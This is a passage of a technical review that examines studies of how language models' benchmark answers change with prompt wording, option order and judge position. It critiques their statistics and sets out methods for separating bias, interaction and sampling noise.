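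The difference was largest on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under the usual marking, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The average correlation between the templates' rankings of four open models also rose, from 0.30 to 0.92. Under the usual marking, numbering the options instead of lettering them had completely reversed the ranking.

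Hua and colleagues report that Gemma-2's accuracy under the judge varied by 0.17, or 17 points, with a standard deviation of 0.005, but these figures cannot both be right. Twelve numbers with a range of R have a standard deviation of at least R/√24, the value reached when ten of them lie exactly halfway between the other two. A standard deviation of 0.005 therefore allows a range of at most about 0.024. A separate table gives Gemma-2's standard deviation as 0.0046 with one judge and 0.0048 with another, so the 0.17 is probably the error, perhaps a misprint for 0.017.

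The improvement in rankings was also smaller on other benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the correlation for the four open models rose from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.90 for this benchmark, but that figure includes three commercial models, and a ranking is easier to reproduce when some models are clearly stronger than the rest. On a mathematics benchmark, the correlation was 0.96 with either marking method, because the usual marker already recognises equivalent expressions.

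This weakens the early findings. Sclar and colleagues used a ranking method similar to the one that failed on ARC-Challenge, and Mizrahi and colleagues used exact matching on their reasoning tasks. Newer models do not explain the difference, since the standard deviation for the older Llama-2-7B-Chat also fell, from 14 points to 1.8, when a judge marked its answers. But Hua and colleagues did not re-mark the outputs of the earlier studies, so their results do not show how much of the 7.5-point median would remain.

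Whether a marking error is only an artefact depends on what the observer wants to predict. A student learns the same thing from "The answer is B" as from "B", but a program that accepts only a single letter will fail on the longer response, which is a real change in behaviour for the company running it. In these experiments, the model's policy changed with the template, but the share of responses that a sensible reader would accept stayed nearly constant.

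### Steady averages and changing answers

Even that constancy applies only to averages. To check the judge, Hua and colleagues paid three students to mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with one model per benchmark. On 73% of the questions, the model was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. The figure was 86% on ARC-Challenge but 52% on GPQA Diamond, where the model got nearly half of the questions right under some templates and wrong under others. With 50 questions, the margin of error on the GPQA Diamond figure is about 14 percentage points.

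Changes on single questions can easily cancel out. Suppose that 140 of 1,000 questions, the proportion that changed on ARC-Challenge, are answered right or wrong by a coin toss under each template, and that the rest never change. The standard deviation of total accuracy is then 0.6 points, close to the half point that Hua and colleagues observed for Gemma-2. The patchwork model's average holds steady for the same reason. The steady averages on ARC-Challenge therefore rule out a large template effect in one direction, but they are consistent with many irregular effects.

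The 73% figure could overstate or understate consistency. It is based only on whether answers were right, so a model that chose two different wrong options would count as consistent. But Hua and colleagues used greedy decoding and ran each template once, so some changes may be switches between two almost equally probable answers. For the mathematics benchmark, they also varied the worked examples, so not all changes there came from wording.

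Gemma-2 gets about 90% of ARC-Challenge questions right under every template, so someone who always predicts a right answer will be correct about 90% of the time without knowing the template. This strategy is less useful on GPQA Diamond, where an observer would have to know which templates help on which questions. Hua and colleagues did not look for a rule that predicts this.

### A very simple task

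Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, looked for wording effects in a task simple enough to expect a perfect score. They asked seven open models whether an item belongs to a short list, for example whether "North" belongs to the set of Hearts, Diamonds, Clubs and Spades. They used 22 sets of four words or numbers. Some sets were complete categories like the card suits, some contained related items, such as four fruits, and some contained unrelated items. The researchers asked about every member, then asked again after deleting that member from the list. For the complete and related sets, they also asked about an outsider. They listed the items in every possible order, for a total of 3,024 questions.

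They then wrote 2,880 templates, a third in English and the rest as short Python snippets. The English templates varied in wording ("set" or "list", "include" or "contain"), punctuation (quotation marks or brackets), and whether the list came before or after the item. Every question appeared in every template, a crossed design that prevents a template from looking good merely because it got easier questions. This gave 8,709,120 prompts per model and about 61 million overall.

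Hergert and colleagues told the models to answer with a single word and searched each response for a yes or a no. They could not classify 0.14% of the responses and counted these as errors, which made up about a tenth of all errors.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrongly accepts a deleted member | Wrongly accepts an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 94.67% | 5.72% | 4.36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.47% | 1.54% | 0.59% |
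| Mistral-24B | 98.51% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99.89% | 0.13% | 0.004% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 98.83% | 0.59% | 0.19% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.47% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.46% | 0.07% | 0.08% |

An observer who always predicts the correct answer will be right 98.6% of the time on average, and nearly 95% of the time for the weakest model. Hergert and colleagues call this performance "unpredictable across all dimensions", which is plainly wrong as a description of the answers. "Unpredictable" could only apply to the errors, and the paper's evidence on whether the errors are predictable is mixed.

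The researchers computed Shapley values to find out which features of the templates mattered. This method from game theory divides a result among the features that contributed to it. Each feature's value is the average change in accuracy when it is added, taken over the different orders in which the features could be added. Some features had what the researchers call a consistent effect. One was whether the list or the item came first, although some models did better with one order and some with the other. In the Python templates, creating the set by splitting a string of words lowered accuracy for every model except the smallest, where it made little difference. Testing membership without a separate helper function lowered accuracy for most models but raised it slightly for Qwen. These look like regular effects of wording, because each is an average over thousands of questions.

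Another regularity in the table is that five of the seven models were more likely to wrongly accept an item that belonged with the listed items, such as "Clubs" when the list held only the other three suits, than an unrelated item such as "North". The difference was slightly reversed in the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, although Hergert and colleagues mention only one of them as an exception.

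Other errors seem much less orderly. Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered that "East" was not in a list of Hearts, Clubs and Spades, but got it wrong when Spades came before Clubs. For each pair of template types, the authors compared error rates on each of the 3,024 questions. The two types of Python template tended to fail on the same questions. English templates had somewhat similar errors if they put the list and the item in the same order. Other pairs showed little similarity, so failures in Python are poor predictors of which questions fail in English.

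One model's errors were also of little help in predicting another's. Most pairs of models made errors on the same prompts only a little more often than chance. The two large Llama models were the clear exception. In one of the two families of English templates, no template produced perfect answers from all seven models, and templates that produced perfect answers from any model most often did so for just one. An observer would have to learn the rules for each model separately, as with the formats that Sclar and colleagues tested.

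So the evidence doesn't establish whether the errors are predictable. Hergert and colleagues report no held-out prediction, and their Shapley values describe the same prompts that produced them. Their design would make a proper test easy. A researcher could estimate the effects of the features from half of the templates and half of the sets, then use them to predict errors on the other half. Because errors are so rare, accuracy would be a poor measure of success, so the researcher should instead check whether prompts predicted to be risky fail more often than the rest.

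### Changes in vocabulary

Two studies from 2026 found clearer regularities by making larger changes to the wording. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues had a language model rewrite three benchmarks, once by replacing words with synonyms and once by changing sentence structure, for example from active to passive. They then tested 23 models on the rewritten versions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 points and new sentence structures by 1.6.

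Replacing words with synonyms lowered the MMLU scores of 22 of the 23 models. The exception was a tiny model that already scored below chance. About 99% of the pairs of models kept the same relative ranking (Kendall's tau = 0.98). From these results, one could predict with some confidence that another capable model would lose between seven and ten points.

The synonyms did not always preserve the meaning. In one example from Kostić and colleagues, the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", and another option changed from "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". The originals are technical terms, and a psychology student might well hesitate over the replacements. The rewriting model did not always follow its instructions to keep specialist terminology. Part of the drop may therefore show only that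 questions are harder when rewriting distorts their meaning.

Results from SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, support this suspicion. The rewriting model had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged, and synonyms lowered the main partial-credit score by an average of 3.4 points, not much more than the 2.7 points lost to changes in sentence structure. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface vocabulary than on grammar, but the large gap on MMLU is weak evidence for that if some of the synonyms changed the question.

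Their finding about size needs a similar correction, because weak models have fewer points to lose. Larger models lost more points on MMLU, and Kostić and colleagues take this as evidence that size can make models more fragile. Guessing scores about 25% on a four-option test. Qwen3-4B started 41 points above that level and lost 9.7, or 24% of its lead over guessing. Qwen3-235B started 60.5 points above it and lost 9.4, or 16%, so by this measure the larger model was more robust. On the other two benchmarks, larger models lost fewer points even without this correction.

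The second study, *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026), tested open-ended requests. It started with 12,000 instructions for tasks such as writing code, telling stories and solving puzzles, and added ten rewritten versions of each, for a total of 132,000 prompts. Qwen-plus answered them all, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores had less variation between versions. This relationship, which Xie and colleagues call a scaling law, accounted for 70% of the variance.

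Some of this relationship is arithmetic. If ten versions of an instruction score 90 and the eleventh scores 30, the one low score reduces the average and produces a standard deviation of about 17. Scores near 100 also have little room to vary. The judge added some variation too, because it scored all 11 answers together and was instructed to use the full scale and to give different scores for even subtle differences. Xie and colleagues did not measure how much the scores would vary if the model answered the same prompt 11 times, so they cannot separate the effect of wording from sampling noise. Several of their rewrites were also not paraphrases, because some added irrelevant stories and others made the request deliberately vague.

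They also report that two kinds of wording were especially common in instructions with high and stable scores: technical terms, such as "algorithm" and "protocol", and explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast". (The title of their chart of these phrases describes the group as highly sensitive, but the caption describes it as robust. The text follows the caption.) They then built a program that adds these to a prompt, and compared the original prompts with the revised ones in six subject areas. The standard deviation of the judge's scores fell in all six, including by 40% for code, 23% for mathematics and 53% for creative writing. Average scores rose in four areas, but fell by 8% in creative writing and slightly in medicine.

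This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing prediction, because Xie and colleagues stated a rule and then acted on it. But they may not have tested it on held-out data. They used 2,000 samples in each of the six areas, exactly 12,000 in total, and do not say whether these were new instructions or the ones they had derived the rule from.

The added words also changed what the prompts asked for. In one example, the original prompt asks for a Python function that sorts a list, and the answers use various sorting methods. The improved prompt specifies QuickSort, so the answers become more alike, because most of the earlier ones would no longer satisfy the request. The rule therefore helps prompt writers predict how much a model's answers will vary. It doesn't help them predict which of two equally specific wordings will get the better answer, which was the question the word swaps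 raised.

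## Experiments that change the order of options

Four options can be ordered in only 24 ways, and the letters A to D recur on every question, so a rule about order should be easier to find than a rule about wording. For example, if a model tends to pick whichever option is labeled A, an observer could learn this from one set of questions and use it to predict the model's answers on the next.

Such a model might favour the letter A (label bias) or the top of the list (position bias). An ordinary prompt can't show which, because A always comes first. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) points out that rotating the options under fixed letters doesn't help, since each option's letter and place change together. Researchers can separate the two biases by reordering the letters. If they letter one list C, A, D, B from top to bottom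 and use a different order for the next question, a model with label bias will keep choosing the same letter wherever it appears, while a model with position bias will keep choosing the same place. They can also remove the letters and ask for the text of the chosen option, which leaves only position bias.

### Early measurements

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on five benchmarks. They used the correct answers to search for the option orders that gave the highest and lowest accuracy. The difference ranged from 13 percentage points on logic puzzles to 53 on abstract algebra for GPT-4, and reached 74 for InstructGPT.

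These gaps are worst cases, because a question adds to the gap if the model gets it right in at least one order and wrong in at least one other. A model that guessed independently in each of 24 orders would almost always meet this condition. The gap therefore measures how many answers can change with the order, but not whether the model favours any letter or position.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested whether 20 models consistently favoured certain options on three benchmarks. In one test, they moved the right answer to the same letter on every MMLU question. LLaMA-30B's accuracy rose from 53% to 68% when the right answer was always A, and fell to 41% when it was always D. GPT-3.5-Turbo did best with C (74%) and worst with D (61%). Models of different sizes often favoured different letters, even when they had the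 same training data. But a single model tended to favour the same letters across subjects, which is consistent with a regular effect.

Zheng and colleagues measured the bias by calculating a model's accuracy separately for questions whose right answer was A, B, C or D, then taking the standard deviation of the four accuracies. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters barely changed it (5.1), but removing them cut it to 1.0, so this model's bias seems to come mostly from the labels. Removing the letters also reduced the bias of most other models, though it raised that of LLaMA-2-13B from 7.5 to 9.6. Zheng and colleagues conclude that label bias is the main cause and that position bias is real but irregular.

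For the open models, Zheng and colleagues changed the scoring method along with the prompt, which complicates the comparison between prompts with and without option letters. They took the most probable letter as the answer when the options had letters, but compared the probabilities of the options' full texts when they didn't. Reading answers from letter probabilities is also similar to the marking method that exaggerated the effect of templates in the study by Hua and colleagues, so some of the measured bias might not appear in written answers.

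### Dividing out the bias

Zheng and colleagues proposed a correction called PriDe, short for debiasing with prior estimation. It assumes that the probability of choosing a letter is proportional to the product of two numbers. One is the prior, which is the model's preference for that letter whatever option it labels. The other is the content probability, which is how likely the model thinks it is that the option is right. In symbols,

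P(letter i) ∝ prior(i) × content(option shown at i).

The prior here includes position bias as well as label bias, because in an ordinary prompt the two go together.

Suppose the priors for A to D are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the content probabilities are 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The option at B has the highest content probability, but the model chooses A.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
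| Prior | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Content probability | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Observed probability (product ÷ 0.26) | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Observed probability ÷ prior | 1.15 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Dividing by the prior restores B. But a researcher sees only the observed probabilities, and has to work out the prior from them:

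1. Take a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and ask each one in four rotations, so that every option appears once beside every letter.
2. For each letter, average the logarithms of its four observed probabilities. All four content probabilities enter each letter's average once, so they raise or lower every letter equally, and any difference between letters comes from the prior.
3. Apply softmax to the four averages. In the example, this gives back 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2.
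4. Average these priors over the sampled questions.
5. Ask each remaining question once, divide its letter probabilities by the average prior, and choose the highest result.

The method doesn't use the answer key. It also saves money, because asking each four-option question in all four rotations would cost four times as much as asking it once.

The formula also implies that a perfectly regular bias will change only some answers. In the example, the prior doubles the odds of the option at A, so that option can overtake a leading option only if the leader's content probability is less than twice its own. If the content probabilities were 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, the option with 0.6 would win in every order. To predict an answer, an observer therefore has to know both the prior and how close the options' content probabilities are.

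### Using the prior on new questions

PriDe estimates a model's bias from some questions and applies the estimate to others, so it makes a held-out prediction. On a benchmark of commonsense questions, a bias estimate from 5% of the questions reduced the average bias of the 20 models from 13.2 points to 6.3. Rotating the options in every question reduced it to 2.0. Correcting with a single set of four or five numbers per model therefore removed more than half as much bias as full rotation. PriDe didn't help every model, and on MMLU it raised the bias of LLaMA-2-70B from 4.1 to 5.7.

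Zheng and colleagues also estimated the prior in one domain and applied it in another, using four subject areas of MMLU and the school science questions of ARC-Challenge. The correction still reduced the bias, though accuracy could fall slightly when the domains were very different. The prior is less stable across prompt formats. LLaMA-30B was biased against option C when the prompt contained no worked examples but towards it when the prompt contained five. An observer would therefore have to estimate the prior again for each prompt format and model.

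The lean that transfers is an average, so it is weaker than a prediction of individual answers. PriDe changed 9.7% of LLaMA-2-70B's answers on MMLU. The model was mostly unsure in these cases, giving its top letter an average probability of 0.35, compared with 0.61 over all questions. About 32% of the changes turned a wrong answer into a right one and 30% did the reverse, so accuracy barely changed.

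### Order effects in current models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test of moving the right answer to each letter in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, using newer models and about 14,000 MMLU questions. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the best and worst letter, in percentage points. For the last two columns, the prompt included an instruction to think step by step before answering.

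| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less bias. This holds only roughly for direct answers, since Qwen3-235B has nearly twice the gap of Qwen3-8B. Answering step by step reduces the gap for most models in English, but in Chinese GPT-5.2 still has a gap of 20.8 points, which is far too large to be chance with 1,425 questions.

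They also describe reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, as almost immune. The evidence is mainly from DeepSeek-V3.2, whose accuracy became nearly uniform across letters with its thinking mode on. DeepSeek-V4 had little bias left to remove. Individual answers can still change even when accuracy is uniform, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

Written reasoning can also make position bias worse. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four small models on choices that reveal their attitude to risk. When the models explained their reasoning first, the estimated position bias rose sharply in three of them (from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B, on the paper's own scale) and changed direction in the fourth. Perhaps reasoning helps mainly when a question has a right answer.

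Models look more sensitive to option order when researchers count changed answers than when they compare accuracies. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) studied models that choose an option in a single pass, without writing any text. Software agents use such models for fast decisions, like selecting a tool. When they shuffled the options, GPT-6 Luna changed 13% of its answers on average over five benchmarks, and 28% on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with up to ten options. GPT-6 Luna gives the same answer when it receives the same request twice, so these changes aren't sampling noise. The open model Qwen3-8B changed 23% of its answers on average and 44% on MMLU-Pro.

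Changing the order of options has much less effect on easy questions. In *Maya a1* (2026), the open model gemma4-31b changed at most 2.4% of its answers on three simple classification tasks. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives a mathematical reason. If a model answers four rotations of a question and its choice changes, at least one of the four answers must be wrong. A model that is right 95% of the time can therefore change its choice on at most 20% of questions. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study by Tamba of four commercial models, in which position bias was detectable only when accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. The effects are therefore smaller in newer models partly because old exams have become easy for them.

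### Judging pairs of answers

Developers often use one model to compare two answers from other models. To check such a judge, they swap the answers and see whether it still prefers the same one. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on the MT-Bench benchmark and measured how far the share of verdicts for the first position differed from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen3-8B. They switched off the built-in reasoning of seven models, including GPT-5.4, so the figures for those seven may not hold for normal use.

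Qwen3-8B also scored 0.992 out of 1 for consistency when it judged the same pair again in the same order. A regular order effect should produce this combination, which Norman and colleagues call a paradox, because the same order pushes the verdict the same way each time.

A judge with no overall preference for either position can still change many verdicts when two answers are swapped, if it favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in others. Among the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for such changes, the median judge changed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions, though Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer on JudgeBench. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared responses that contained advertising. Their verdicts were inconsistent after a swap 31% of the time on average, and 24% of the time for the most consistent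 judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found rates of 25% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76% for the older Llama3-8B.

The direction of a model's position bias can also depend on the task. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six models compare school texts for how easy they were to understand, and student essays for quality. GPT-5.4-mini changed 20% of its verdicts on the texts and 27% on the essays when the order was swapped. It had favoured whichever item came first in 97% of the changed verdicts on the texts but only 3% of those on the essays, where it nearly always favoured the second. Four of the six models reversed direction between the tasks in this way. The pattern was very reliable within each task, but someone who learned it from one task would have predicted the wrong direction on the other.

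Claude Haiku 4.5 shows a similar dependence. Its lean was only 4.1 points on MT-Bench. But when it compared summaries of news articles in *BayesJudge* (2026), the order affected its verdicts in 908 cases. It favoured the second summary in 794 of these and the first in only one, while the other 113 had no clear direction.

Brocai and Becker also found that order matters most when two texts are close in quality. In the quarter of school-text pairs with the closest teacher ratings, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on 66% of pairs after the order was swapped, compared with 96% in the quarter with the ratings furthest apart. They didn't report how often the judge changed its verdict on an identical prompt, so some of the changes on close pairs may be noise. But noise can't explain the judge's preference for one position, because it would favour both equally.

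### What remains after correction

Ok and colleagues studied how much of the order effect a prior like PriDe's accounts for, using 41 open models and 12 benchmarks. They rotated the options of every question and counted how often the model chose each letter. If the model sticks with one option, its answers land once on every letter. Only questions where its choice changes can make the totals uneven. The standard deviation of the letters' shares is therefore exactly

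(share of questions whose answer changes) × (unevenness of the letters chosen on those questions).

One model might change its answer on 10% of questions with an unevenness of 0.20, and another on 40% with an unevenness of 0.05. Both would have a bias score of 0.02, but any single answer from the second would be much less reliable.

The letter prior predicts the unevenness well. Ok and colleagues estimated it from 5% of the questions. On the rest, answers that changed tended towards the letters with higher prior probability. On four-option benchmarks, the median similarity between the prior and the pattern of changing answers was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. Dividing out the prior made the choice of letters more even, but hardly reduced the number of questions on which the answer changed.

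That is strong evidence against a simple version of PriDe's formula. If a model had one prior for all questions and its content probabilities didn't depend on the order, dividing by that prior would eliminate every change. A question counts as changed even if only one rotation gives a different answer, so the correction may have made some answers more consistent without lowering the count. Still, much of the order effect must vary with the question or with the arrangement of its options.

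Huang and colleagues rotated the options through every position and averaged the logarithms of each option's probabilities. Because every option takes every place once, whatever the starting order, this cancels any preference for a letter, even one that depends on the option, such as a model giving "Paris" a higher probability in third place. Yet when they shuffled the options and averaged again, Qwen3-8B still changed 12% of its answers and GPT-6 Luna 7%, about half as many as without averaging. An option's score must therefore also depend on how the other options are arranged around it, which a list of letter preferences can't describe.

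Shuffling the options changes answers much more often when the choice is close. To measure closeness without any effect of order, Huang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B judge each of 20 options separately. Shuffling changed 7% of answers when the leading option had at least 99.9% of the total probability, and more than a third when it had less than 80%. The model's confidence when it saw all the options together was a much weaker sign that an answer would change, averaging at least 93% even on the doubtful questions. Ok and colleagues measured the gap between the probabilities of the top two options in a single order. In a typical model and benchmark, there is about an 85% chance that a randomly chosen question whose answer changes has a smaller gap than one whose answer doesn't.

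So an observer can predict fairly well which questions are at risk by looking at how close the choice between options is. But any disturbance will change close choices first, even random ones like the patchwork model's coin tosses, so this pattern doesn't show that the effect of order is regular. To predict the answer, the observer must also know which of the close options a new order will favour.

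Pezeshkpour and Hruschka looked for a rule for this. They had each model rank the options, then checked where its top two choices stood when reordering changed the answer. For GPT-4 with five options, putting the first choice at the top of the list and the second choice at the bottom favoured the first choice most. To test the best placements, they put the right answer in the first choice's position and a leading rival from the model's ranking in the second choice's, then reversed the placement to hurt the right answer. This reproduced between 20% and 72% of the gap between the best and worst orderings. A simple rule about two options can therefore account for a substantial part of the effect, but they had found the placements on the same benchmarks, so the result doesn't show how well the rule would work on new ones.

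## Dividing the variation among sampling, wording and question

Much of the effect of option order varies from question to question, and the same may be true of other changes to a prompt. Researchers separate the variation in a model's answers by source to find out how much of an effect is common to all questions.

### The law of total variance

Suppose a researcher asks many questions in several wordings and runs each prompt several times. Let Y be the result of a single run, which is 1 if the model answers correctly (or cooperates) and 0 if it doesn't. The law of total variance splits the variance of Y into three terms:

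$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_Q(E[Y|Q]) + E_Q[\mathrm{Var}_W(E[Y|Q,W])] + E[\mathrm{Var}(Y|Q,W)]$

Here Q is the question, W is the wording and E is an average. The first term measures how much the questions' average results differ. The second measures how much a question's result changes between wordings, averaged over questions. The third is sampling noise.

The second term is the same for the register and patchwork models, so it can't tell a regular effect from an irregular one. For that, the researcher needs a crossed design, in which every question appears in every wording. The result of run r of question q in wording w is then

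$Y_{qwr} = \mu + a_q + b_w + c_{qw} + e_{qwr}$

where μ is the overall average and a is how far the question's average lies from it. The main effect of wording, b, is the shift that a wording causes on average over all questions. The interaction, c, is whatever else the wording does to this particular question, and e is the random deviation of one run. The variances of these parts add up:

$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \sigma^2_{question} + \sigma^2_{wording} + \sigma^2_{interaction} + \sigma^2_{run}$

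The two middle parts add up to the second term of the law. That term is entirely main effect in the register model and entirely interaction in the patchwork model.

A large main effect of wording is a simple rule that predicts how a tested wording will shift the answer to a new question. To predict the effect of an untested wording, the researcher has to find a feature that the effective wordings share, such as formality.

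A large interaction between wording and question is harder to interpret. It shows that no rule about wording alone will predict the answers well, but a rule that also uses some feature of the question might. Suppose formal wording raises cooperation from 20% to 80% on questions about money and lowers it from 80% to 20% on questions about time. With equal numbers of each, the main effect of wording is zero and its whole effect is interaction, yet anyone who knows the topic can predict it. The variances would be the same if the questions in each group had nothing in common. To look for a rule, a researcher can add topic to the model, check how much of the interaction it accounts for, and then test it on new questions.

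### Separating interaction from noise

A researcher who runs each prompt only once can't separate the interaction from sampling noise. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) acknowledges this for its own crossed design, which has one observation per combination of factors. With R runs per prompt, the researcher can estimate the noise from the differences between runs. The average of R runs still contains noise with variance $\sigma^2_{run}/R$, which the researcher must subtract from the estimated interaction variance. The result can be negative. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) takes a negative result to mean that the design can't separate the factor from noise, not that the factor has no effect.

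One run is enough if the method of scoring involves no randomness. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, used such a method to score open models on school science questions and three other benchmarks. They combined four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the options to make 16 configurations. They then asked how reliably a single configuration shows which questions a model finds hard. After separating out shifts that affect every question equally, reliability is

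$\rho = \sigma^2_{question} / (\sigma^2_{question} + \sigma^2_{interaction})$

It was at most 0.65 for every model, so the interaction made up at least 35% of the remaining variance. None of the interaction is sampling noise, though some of it comes from option order rather than wording.

Averaging over K configurations raises the reliability to Kρ/(1 + (K − 1)ρ). If ρ is 0.65, the average over all 16 has a reliability of 0.97. We can therefore estimate fairly precisely how often a model gets a given question right across configurations, and still be unsure whether it will get that question right under the next one.

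### Typos, padding and paraphrases

The broadest recent study of this kind comes from Meta. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied 15 edits to the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks. They sorted the edits into four types:

- Word-level errors include typos, split or merged words, stray spaces and missing small words such as "of".
- Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
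- Added text gives the model a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement of the question.
- Paraphrases, written by GPT-4o, change the vocabulary, the sentence structure or both.

The table shows how many percentage points each model lost under the most harmful edit of each type, averaged over the benchmarks. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model | Word-level errors | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
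|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | none |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | none |

Paraphrases raised the scores of the two Llama 3.1 models by two or three points. The program gave each word a 50% chance of getting a typo, which is far more typos than a careless user would make. A model judged 2,400 of the questions with the riskiest word-level edits and found that only five had lost essential information, which suggests that the questions were still answerable.

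Some of these effects have a predictable direction. Typos, quotation marks at the ends of the prompt and missing small words each lowered the average accuracy of all eight models. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as Romanou and colleagues added more typos to the prompts for two of the models. Extra spaces and line breaks had small, erratic effects.

Romanou and colleagues also divided the variance in whether answers were right or wrong. Their brittleness score is the share that comes from a model getting the same question right in some versions and wrong in others. It was about half for most of the open models and somewhat over a quarter for the two commercial ones.

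The within-question share of the variance combines the main effect of the edits, their interaction with the questions, and sampling noise. Romanou and colleagues treat the edits as nested within questions, as if each question had its own set, although they applied the same 15 edits to every question. Their published averages allow a rough estimate of the main effect. Qwen3-8B's accuracy has a variance of about 0.0019 across the original prompt and the 15 edited versions. The model is right 76% of the time on average, which gives a total variance of about 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.18, so the main effect accounts for about 1% of the total. For Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest drops in accuracy, the figure is about 2%. The rest of the within-question variance, nearly half of the total, must come from interaction, noise, or effects that differ between benchmarks and cancel in the average. Knowing which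 edits lower accuracy on average would therefore help very little in predicting a single answer.

Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so it is unclear how much of the rest is noise. They assume repeated runs would vary little, and describe the within-question share as an upper limit on the effect of the edits. But the models could write up to 32,768 tokens before answering, and long chains of reasoning can diverge even at temperature zero.

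The scoring method may also have added to the share. The program read only answers enclosed in a special tag. When the prompt included worked examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7%, far below chance, so many of its replies probably had no answer inside the tag.

On MMLU and GPQA, more than half of the variance was within questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models have nearly mastered these tests, so the models differ mainly in robustness. This explanation is doubtful for GPQA, because its graduate-level questions are hard for small models. A model that is guessing will also change its answer from one version of a question to the next.

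### Studies with repeated runs

Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, ran every prompt 25 times, which let them separate sampling noise from the effect of wording. They asked five open models for numerical estimates on subjects such as travel, health and personal finance. Each task had 12 versions that asked for different things, for example by changing the income in a tax question. They also made ten paraphrases for each task by translating the request through several languages and back into English.

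They report the three terms of the law of total variance as shares that add up to one. Intent sensitivity, the question term, is the share due to differences in what the user wants. Articulation sensitivity is the share due to paraphrasing, and model uncertainty is the share due to repeated runs. Intent accounted for about 20% of the variance in the two smallest models (Llama 3B and 8B), whose answers varied mostly at random, and about 50% in the three larger ones (Gemma 12B and 27B, and Llama 70B).

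The larger models were also more sensitive to paraphrasing, even relative to their sensitivity to intent. Kunievsky and Evans see this as a sign of overfitting to the surface of the text. These shares describe the models at a temperature of 1, and lower temperatures reduced the random share, especially for the small models. Because they used each paraphrase with different versions of its task, their data could show whether a paraphrase shifts all the estimates the same way. The published shares don't show this, because articulation sensitivity combines the main effect of the paraphrase with its interaction with the task version.

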